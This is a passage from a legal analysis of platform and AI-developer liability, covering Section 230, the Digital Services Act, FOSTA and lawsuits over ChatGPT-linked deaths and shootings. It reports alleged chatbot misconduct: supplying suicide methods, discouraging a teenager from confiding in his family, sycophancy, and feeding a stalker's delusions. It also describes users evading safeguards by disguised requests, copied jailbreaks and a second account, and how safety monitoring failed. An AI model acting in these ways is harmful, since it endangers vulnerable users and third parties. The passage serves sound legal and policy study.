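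No platform has anything comparable to Content ID for defamation. Different legal rules may partly explain this, but defamation is also much harder to detect automatically. A computer can match a song to a recording, but it has no reference file for checking whether a restaurant really poisoned a customer. Among the filters in AI models, matching known abuse images is more like Content ID, while judging whether medical advice is safe is more like detecting defamation.

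### Europe protects the attempt

Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for any illegal content its users store if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. On its own, this rule would recreate the Prodigy problem, because a service that searches for illegal posts is more likely to know about them.

Under Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a service doesn't lose its protection "solely because" it voluntarily looks for illegal content, in good faith and with diligence. But if a moderator finds a clearly illegal post and leaves it up, Article 7 doesn't excuse the service, because it now knows about the post. A company could still decide that it is safer not to look, but it has much less reason to than Prodigy had.

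The act also requires the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue for failing to do so. In terms of the economic models, Europe combined limited liability with a public standard, whereas Section 230 removed much of the liability without setting a standard to replace it.

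### What happened when Congress narrowed the immunity

In March 2018, after the outcry over Backpage, Congress passed FOSTA, which the president signed in April. FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and it removed Section 230's protection against certain civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, assessed the results in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). By March 2021, almost three years later, prosecutors had charged the new crime in only one case. They told the auditors they had succeeded with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering. One person had sued for damages under the new provision, and a court had dismissed the case. The market had split among many sites, several of which had moved abroad, where American investigators found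 it harder to gather evidence.

Lawful services reacted much faster than prosecutors. Within days of the vote in Congress, Craigslist closed its entire personals section rather than work out which ads were legal. It said it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services.

Blunt and Wolf (2020), in *Erased*, surveyed sex workers about the period after the law. Of the 98 who answered online, more than 70% reported greater financial instability and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were not a random sample. More importantly, the FBI had seized Backpage five days before the president signed the law, so neither Blunt and Wolf nor the auditors could cleanly separate the law's effects from those of the seizure.

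FOSTA is therefore decent evidence that vague liability makes cautious companies withdraw, but poor evidence about liability in general. The law did not clearly define what moderation would be good enough. Kolstad and colleagues modeled a similar situation, but a platform facing an uncertain standard can also close the service, rather than only take too much or too little care.

### From posts to product design

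Thousands of American lawsuits now try to avoid Section 230 by challenging how companies designed their platforms rather than what users posted. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, Section 230 bars a claim if the duty the company allegedly broke would require it to monitor other people's content.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child. One day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In June, the Los Angeles judge refused to order a new trial, ruling that Section 230 doesn't cover the companies' design choices and noting that the jury had been told repeatedly not to consider content (The American Bazaar, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). The highest court in Massachusetts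 let a similar case against Meta go ahead in April (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, 2026).

Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) says the jury in the New Mexico case found Meta liable for unconscionable trade practices over what it had told the public about safety. A company that advertises its safeguards can thus be liable for exaggerating them, even where the law doesn't require it to have any.

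Brown (2026), in *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict*, argues that calling a case "product design" gets around Section 230 and will end up restricting everyone's speech and privacy. Design and content are hard to separate. In the states' federal case against Meta, the judge threw out claims about the personalized feed, infinite scroll and push notifications under Section 230, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposed the suit. She let the states continue with claims about cosmetic filters, time-management tools and multiple accounts.

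On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided that Section 230 is a defense to liability and doesn't give companies a right to avoid being sued. A platform that loses an early motion must therefore usually wait until the case ends to appeal. Techdirt, a technology site that strongly supports Section 230, objects that quick dismissal of bad cases was the law's main benefit. Meta can afford a trial, but a small forum that can't may delete a lawful post after one threatening letter.

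Trial in the states' case began eight days later, and Meta settled on August 26. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and give an independent auditor broad access. It must also stop making misleading statements about its safety features. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

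Meta owes $12.19 billion over ten years, and the sum rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*, says those platforms are TikTok and Google's YouTube, which would each have to contribute about $5.3 billion. Meta says it wants them to join because teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". A company will struggle to sustain a safeguard alone if it drives customers away, much as the two firms in Laufer and colleagues' game needed a legal minimum to keep their promises.

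The settlement covers more than the lawsuit could have. It silences notifications at night and during school and gives teenagers the option of a feed that isn't personalized, although the judge had dismissed the claims about both features. The threat of liability for one part of the product led to changes in another that the law still protected.

New Mexico's attorney general told Fortune that Meta's settlement was weaker than what his state had won in court (*Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026). The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center, welcomed the default limits but criticized Meta for leaving the personalized feed on unless a teenager turns it off, because optional safety tools often reach only a small fraction of young people. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and suits by families and school districts continue. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled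 one in early November, two days before opening statements and just after Meta did (Kitson, 2026, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*).

It is too early to know whether the new limits will make children healthier, but the suits show that liability can change safeguards that immunity had left to the companies for years. Meta introduced special accounts for teenagers in 2024, a year after the states sued, though parents and Congress were also criticizing it at the time.

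These cases may bring back a version of the Prodigy problem. In testimony to the US Senate, Leary (2026) pointed to internal research showing that companies knew their platforms could harm children and failed to adopt proper safety measures. Because such documents help victims' cases, a company's lawyers may conclude that it is safest to stop the research. Only a duty to study the risks, like the one Europe imposes on its largest platforms, removes that option.

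### When the platform writes the words

Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that another party provided. It defines the provider of information as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. The main question is therefore whether a chatbot's answer counts as someone else's information.

A developer could argue that the model only rearranges other people's text in response to a user's prompt. Courts have protected search engines that show automatically chosen extracts from websites, and a chatbot's summary isn't always very different. But a chatbot can produce a false accusation that appears in none of its sources, and then there is no other author to sue.

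Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks it doesn't cover chatbots. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*. Neither opinion binds a court. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* (2026) reports that no court had extended the protection to AI-generated text by February 2026. Its author represents a man suing Google over such text.

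In the closest rulings so far, platforms have been safer from liability when they used AI to moderate users' content than when they used it to help create that content. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes a 2024 decision that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In two other cases, the same federal court found that Meta might lose protection where its AI tools had helped to create or improve advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the more recent of these, Bouck v. Meta, was an early ruling that assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

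AI companies have been slow to rely on Section 230. A legal expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, did not raise it in defending a suit over harm to a user. Google did not include it among its three grounds for dismissal in a case brought by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's chatbots kept falsely accusing him of crimes even after he first complained in 2023. Adams (2026) let the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, proceed in July. The ruling did not decide the new questions about AI because Google had assumed, for its motion, that a chatbot's output can be defamatory.

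Starbuck's complaints resemble copyright notices, but a chatbot has no post to take down. The developer would have to stop the model from making similar claims in new words, perhaps with a filter on his name, which might also block true statements. A notice-and-takedown rule for chatbots would therefore have to define a reasonable response.

Techdirt reports that the Regional Court of Munich treated the AI summaries above Google's search results as Google's own content in a case over false statements about two publishers.

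A deployer might have a better argument for Section 230 immunity than a developer. A shop that runs a chatbot on another company's model could say that "another" party, the developer, provided the answer. If a court agreed, Section 230 would shield the businesses that decide where to use the model from liability for its answers. The argument would be weaker for a shop that wrote the chatbot's instructions and supplied its documents, because the shop would be partly responsible for creating the answer. Anyone who reposts a chatbot's false claim under their own name also risks being treated as its speaker.

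### Which lesson carries over

The case for giving AI developers their own Section 230 depends on whether current law would treat them like Prodigy. For the most part, it doesn't seem to. Prodigy's moderation moved it into a stricter legal category, whereas negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so good safeguards normally count in its favor. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), OpenAI defeated a defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer without needing immunity. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Georgia court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings and partly on its extensive efforts to reduce such errors.

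The old problem could return if liability depends on what a developer knows, because a developer that monitors conversations may learn that a user is dangerous, while one that never looks can say it didn't know. Under a rule modeled on Article 7, monitoring alone wouldn't make a developer liable, but courts could still consider what it did with what it found.

Full immunity for developers would go much further than this problem requires. It would also shift more liability to users, who can be as hard to find as the person who posted Zeran's number, and to deployers, who can't repair the model. Conditional protection, such as the AI safe harbors some legislators have proposed, is better only if the condition is updated as the technology changes. The service in the last row of the table does only the minimum, as Shavell's firms do under immunity. A statute that lists today's filters would give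 an AI developer the same reason to do nothing beyond installing them.

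## The ChatGPT death suits: a bypassed safeguard as a defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its rules and worked around its safeguards. The maker of the molding machine escaped liability in 1980 with a similar argument, but in that case an employer had defeated the guard and an employee was hurt, whereas here the person accused of bypassing the safeguards was a child and was also the one who died. OpenAI both developed and deployed ChatGPT, so the family bears any part of the loss that OpenAI avoids. Both sides' accounts are allegations, not court findings.

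### What the family claims

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025) and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, contains seven claims. The first four are design defect and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence. The others are a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim for the parents' own loss, and a survival action, which covers claims Adam could have brought himself. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

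In its design claims, the family alleges that ChatGPT's filter was weak and also that OpenAI built the chatbot to make users dependent on it, with a memory for personal details, a human-like manner and a tendency to agree with whatever the user says.

In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, so OpenAI would have to justify its safeguards.

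But this kind of strict liability applies only to products, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically treated software as a service. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The closest precedent is Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), about a 14-year-old who died after using Character.AI. A federal judge in Florida let the mother's product claims go ahead because they concerned design features of the app. According to National Law Review, the ruling treated the chatbot as a product for those claims, but an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, describes the question as still open. The case settled before the court reached the merits. If a California court decides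 that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines would still have their negligence claims.

### Did OpenAI loosen its own rules?

The family alleges that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that OpenAI ended these refusals in May 2024, days before it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Under the new rules, the model was to give users a space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the family says, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care.

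OpenAI publishes these rules in its Model Spec, so their wording is easy to check. In the May 2024 version, OpenAI also told the model to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. The dispute is about whether the change weakened a protection and why OpenAI made it. The family says OpenAI wanted people to spend more time with ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that a flat refusal leaves a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. A jury applying the second Barker test would have to weigh the benefit of letting the conversation continue against the danger.

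Edelson PC also alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that ten times as many of his messages contained self-harm language. The lawyers link this to the February change. The timing fits, but they also say Adam was already in serious distress before February, so a worsening condition could explain the increase by itself.

### OpenAI's answer

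In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

OpenAI states its misuse defense in one sentence, which Tangermann quotes in full in *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*. To the extent that anything "caused" the death, OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Defense lawyers usually list every argument they might need at this stage because they can lose the ones they leave out, so the sentence doesn't show how heavily OpenAI would rely on misuse at trial.

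OpenAI based the argument on its terms of use. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) lists three rules that OpenAI cited: teenagers need a parent's or guardian's consent, users must not bypass protective measures, and nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. TechSpot reported that OpenAI also pointed to a clause in which users agree not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. The company's lawyers say that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

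Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He also said the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life. OpenAI says the family quoted only selected parts of the chats. It gave the court the complete transcripts under seal, so the public can't check how Adam disguised his requests or how much this changed the answers he got.

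### The same safeguard as evidence for both sides

In their original complaint, the parents alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI's referrals and the flags the family cites come from the same conversations, and each side can use the other's evidence.

| Fact or allegation | What OpenAI can argue | What the family can argue |
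|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT pointed Adam to help more than 100 times | It responded to the danger | It recognized the danger and kept talking |
| The terms forbid use for self-harm | Adam crossed a clear line | OpenAI expected people to try this |
| The system flagged 377 messages | OpenAI was watching for harm | OpenAI did not act on what it found |
| OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material | Those requests are easier to recognize | It could have stopped these chats too |

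The complaint makes the comparison with copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The comparison helps show that OpenAI had the technology to stop a conversation, but not that stopping would have been safer for someone in distress.

The figure of more than 100 referrals means little unless we know how many there should have been. If the family's count is right and each referral responded to a different flagged message, 100 referrals would cover only about a quarter of the flagged messages. Referrals also don't address the claim of failure to warn, because they tell users where to find help, whereas the families who sued OpenAI say the company should have told people about the risks of ChatGPT itself.

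On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. This may be the company's most damaging statement. If it is correct, the safeguards were weakest for the people who talked to ChatGPT the most. But OpenAI published the post four months after Adam died, so the family would still have to find out what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT.

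OpenAI's best precedent on safeguards is Walters, the Georgia defamation case in which its warnings and efforts to reduce errors counted as reasonable care. The judge added that holding OpenAI liable just for running a system that can make mistakes "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. The Raines claim strict liability as well as negligence, so this reasoning helps OpenAI against only the two negligence claims among their four product claims. The plaintiff in Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

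Another possible defense is that nobody knows how to design a safer model. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, on how hard it is to know why a model chooses the words it does. If no one programmed an answer, it may be difficult to say which part of the design was defective. This argument looks weaker against a demand for better safeguards around the model, because a classifier can end a conversation even if nobody understands how the model works inside.

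### Does the misuse defense hold up?

If the terms are as OpenAI describes them, Adam probably broke at least one. But OpenAI instructed the model in its rules to keep talking with people who brought up suicide, while prohibiting users in its terms from using ChatGPT for suicide. Permitted use ended somewhere between telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and asking it for help to act on them, and a 16-year-old in crisis could hardly be expected to know where.

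The claim that Adam's use was unforeseeable is the weakest part of the defense. California's standard jury instruction makes misuse a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. By forbidding a use, a company shows that it foresaw it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The estimate dates from after Adam's death, but such conversations can't have been rare six months earlier. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if it described the misuse more narrowly, as that of a user who hid his intentions for months. But courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a jury that reads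 the chats may not think he hid his intentions well.

Even if the misuse was foreseeable, it can reduce the damages in proportion to Adam's share of the fault. California compares a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, which should keep his share well below an adult's.

The terms of use are also a weak basis for holding a minor responsible. California lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs or the estate's representative can cancel instead. Adam's parents could try to cancel the agreement that OpenAI accuses him of breaking. Their wrongful death claim is also their own, and they were not parties to his agreement. Even if they canceled it, OpenAI could still present its terms as warnings that Adam ignored. The terms would then have to meet the tests for a warning, including whether a teenager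 was likely to read them.

OpenAI would also have to connect the broken rule to the death. If a car runs a red light and hits an unlicensed driver, the missing license didn't cause the crash. Adam's lack of parental consent is similar, unless OpenAI can show that his parents would have supervised him more closely if he had asked. The rule against bypassing safeguards is more closely connected to the death, because ChatGPT might have refused an undisguised request. OpenAI would need to identify the answers Adam got by disguising his requests and show that they mattered more than the ones he got without doing so.

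OpenAI's broader argument about causation is stronger. OpenAI says Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years, so he might have died even without ChatGPT. American courts have also been reluctant to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a church's pastoral counselors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. The Raines can reply that they are suing over a product that made their son worse, not over a failure to rescue him. His history also makes him the kind of user a self-harm safeguard is meant to protect.

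### How hard should a safeguard be to bypass?

Legal scholars have proposed that only sophisticated circumvention should break the causal chain between a developer and the harm. Someone who spends weeks writing software to defeat a model's filters would take over the responsibility, but someone who gives the chatbot a false reason for a question would not. This would give developers a reason to fix the easy bypasses, which are the ones ordinary people find. The proposal is also consistent with the molding machine case, in which the employer had to cut through a safety gate.

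Under this rule, OpenAI would probably lose the argument in Raine. Disguising the purpose of a question takes no technical skill, and Adam's parents alleged in their original complaint that ChatGPT itself had told him how to present such requests.

The proposal would be harder to apply to a copied jailbreak. One person may need great skill to discover it, but thousands of others can then paste it from a website. If the test is the inventor's skill, the developer escapes responsibility for a bypass that anyone can use. A better test seems to be how hard the bypass was for this user at the time, which would also give the developer a reason to fix published jailbreaks quickly.

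Even a simple lie by the user should sometimes help the defence. A pharmacist who sells medicine to a customer with a believable story is usually not to blame for what the customer does with it, but would have much less excuse after hearing that customer talk about suicide for months. The family alleges that ChatGPT had a persistent memory and access to Adam's own words, which would put it closer to the pharmacist who had heard the warnings.

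### The California cases move slowly

Raine is now one of 12 lawsuits against OpenAI being handled together in San Francisco as JCCP 5431. Judge Stephen Murphy joined them in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re*, dated February 3, 2026. In the eight cases covered by the original request, five of the users had died, aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Four of the five families also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. They want to use the alleged violation as proof of negligence, so they wouldn't have to show separately what reasonable care required.

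OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order suspended every case until a judge took charge of the whole group, and until then the parties couldn't file further challenges to the complaints. The Raines therefore lost some of the lead they had from suing first. Coordination also helps the families, because lawyers can collect OpenAI's internal records on its safeguards once and use them in every case.

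By late July 2026, there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the families' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, and that he began planning for litigation that could last for years. More suits followed in October, including one from Lebanon over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

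A related case is proceeding in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his own estate sued it in federal court. OpenAI asked for the federal suit to be paused or dismissed because of the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, because he doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one, according to the Daily Journal (2026). Two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same user's conversations. The ruling didn't address whether ChatGPT was defective.

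### The states sue over what OpenAI promised

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, with an emphasis on what it told parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

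A state that sues over misleading claims avoids much of the misuse defense. It usually has to prove that the claims were likely to deceive people, but it doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so it matters much less whether a user broke the terms.

This defence also creates a problem for OpenAI. The states allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get around, and in the San Francisco case OpenAI says that a 16-year-old got around them repeatedly. The more it stresses how he did so, the easier it becomes for a state to argue that the safeguards were weaker than parents had reason to believe. OpenAI can answer that it never promised perfection, since it said in response to the states' suits that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). But in the same statement it advertised its protections for young users as "industry-leading"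 and said that many competitors lack them.

### Did the lawsuits make ChatGPT safer?

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and introduced them about a month later, in September 2025. In August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger guardrails and more parental controls. The timing of the first change strongly suggests that the lawsuit contributed to it.

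But OpenAI was under pressure from several sources. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the next month. Meta also tightened its chatbots' rules for teenagers in August 2025, after a Reuters investigation and criticism from senators. Bad publicity can evidently lead a company to change its safeguards without a death suit. Because death suits also bring plenty of publicity, separating its effect from that of the legal threat would take something like the seat belt studies, with many developers facing lawsuits at different times and a consistent measure of how their models respond to users in crisis.

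The new parental controls don't prove that the old design was careless, and California courts don't admit evidence of later improvements to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. The state's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability, so the Raines could use the controls to support their strict liability claims. The federal rule also bars such evidence to prove a design defect, but allows it to show that a safer design was possible if the company denies it.

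Parental controls may also shift some responsibility to parents. If a parent never turns them on and a child is harmed, OpenAI could argue that the family declined a safeguard, as the school bus buyer declined the optional alarm. But many parents don't know what their children discuss with a chatbot, so a jury may ask whether OpenAI told them enough to make that choice.

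## When a safeguard flags a dangerous user

Most lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT involve users who harmed themselves. When a user plans to hurt someone else, monitoring can do more than a refusal because it identifies the dangerous account to the developer and records when the developer found out. Police and victims can use that record, so monitoring arguably strengthens liability more than any other safeguard, though so far much of that liability has been OpenAI's.

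### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI published an outline of its process in August 2025. Software looks for users who seem to be planning to harm others and passes their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". It doesn't report people who threaten only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. Mall (2026), in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, quotes the policy in full. (Elizabeth Mall is suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, described below.)

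Even if OpenAI reports nobody, police investigating a crime can get a suspect's stored chats with a warrant, and victims who sue can ask a court to order the chats released. Both would be possible without safety monitoring, because they require only an ordinary chat history. Monitoring adds an early warning and evidence of what the company knew.

### The alleged stalker's account

In April 2026, a woman suing anonymously asked a San Francisco court to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT. She alleges that the chatbot fed his delusions about her and encouraged him to send her death threats. She says it also produced false clinical reports describing her as abusive, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

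Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) gives her account of the monitoring. In August 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated his account. The next day, a human reviewer decided this was a mistake, although the chats named people he was targeting. She says OpenAI also failed to act on a notice of abuse she sent. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and making bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and he later left a mental health facility because of what she calls a procedural failure by the state.

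OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, when it first heard about the situation. She sued the next day. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer ban, and to give her lawyers the man's chats by April 17.

The judge issued this emergency order without deciding whether her allegations were true. But it turned a voluntary suspension into a legal obligation, so OpenAI could no longer reverse it as its reviewer allegedly had in August. The order also got her the evidence within days, and she could use the chats against both the man and OpenAI. If her account is right, the August flag makes it hard for OpenAI to say that it first heard of the danger in April, a difficulty it would not have faced if it had never looked for dangerous users.

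### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. An OpenAI vice president explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered both banning it and reporting it to the police. They banned it but did not report it because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

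About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity, and some wanted to call the Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, in which Edelson, the law firm that represents the Raines, summarizes press reports. The government of British Columbia, which is also suing OpenAI, alleges that the review team recommended a report and the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. OpenAI has said that reporting users too often could cause distress, for example if officers turn up unannounced at a young person's home.

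Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. OpenAI no longer requires a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before it will report that user, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the June account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

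O'Leary dates some of this work to "several months" before her letter of February 26, so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the shooting. If it did, reviewing the accounts it had already banned might have led to a report in time. Developers should probably review at least their most serious past bans whenever they change their reporting rules.

### The fight over her chats

Survivors, families and the province have sued OpenAI in California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal accuse the company of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, so it might also blame those responsible for these areas if the cases go to trial.

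OpenAI refused the province's request for Van Rootselaar's chats. In court, it also tried to keep them secret, partly by citing the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. federal law that restricts what companies may disclose of their users' messages. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the chats released, except for advice on making weapons and explosives. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If other courts agree, developers will find it harder to use privacy law to keep such records from victims.

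*OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes OpenAI's motion to dismiss the cases. OpenAI had filed the motion weeks before the ruling, but a less redacted version became public only afterwards. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs say an update in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that after several safety responses she complained about the new model and said she would use other AI tools. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

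As with the referrals in the Raine case, both sides can use these numbers. The refusals show that a safeguard was working, but each one also gave OpenAI a chance to notice her. The number that came from the second account matters because OpenAI had already judged her too dangerous to serve. The drop in her use is good evidence that the new model gave her less of what she wanted, but much weaker evidence that anybody was safer, since she may have found it elsewhere.

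### The Florida State University suits

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. State authorities say he asked ChatGPT about weapons and about when and where the campus was busiest. First-degree murder usually requires proof of planning, so his chats could help convict him. This may be the clearest example of chat records supporting a user's own liability, although prosecutors can use stored chats whether or not anyone flagged them.

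Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She argues that ChatGPT should have had a guardrail to alert someone that police might need to investigate (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Mall sued in July, and Askins (2026) filed a suit with closely matching text the same day. Reese Gourley, a student whom the gunman shot, sued in August and also wants punitive damages (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

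Mall makes the most useful argument about monitoring. She treats the system that sends conversations to human reviewers as a design feature of ChatGPT, like its memory or personality. On that view, the failure to flag Ikner was a product defect, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew of him.

OpenAI first responded that ChatGPT gave Ikner facts widely available online and didn't encourage him. In a motion to dismiss one of the suits, it argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow has disputed the company's further defense that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

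Whether OpenAI could have known depends on how the chats read together. Many students ask when the student union is busy, and many people ask about guns or past shootings. Mall alleges that Ikner asked about all of these and about what would happen after a shooting at his own university. If she describes the chats fairly, a reviewer who saw the whole history would have had good reason to worry, but software that checks one message at a time might not have flagged anything.

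### Florida's proposed law

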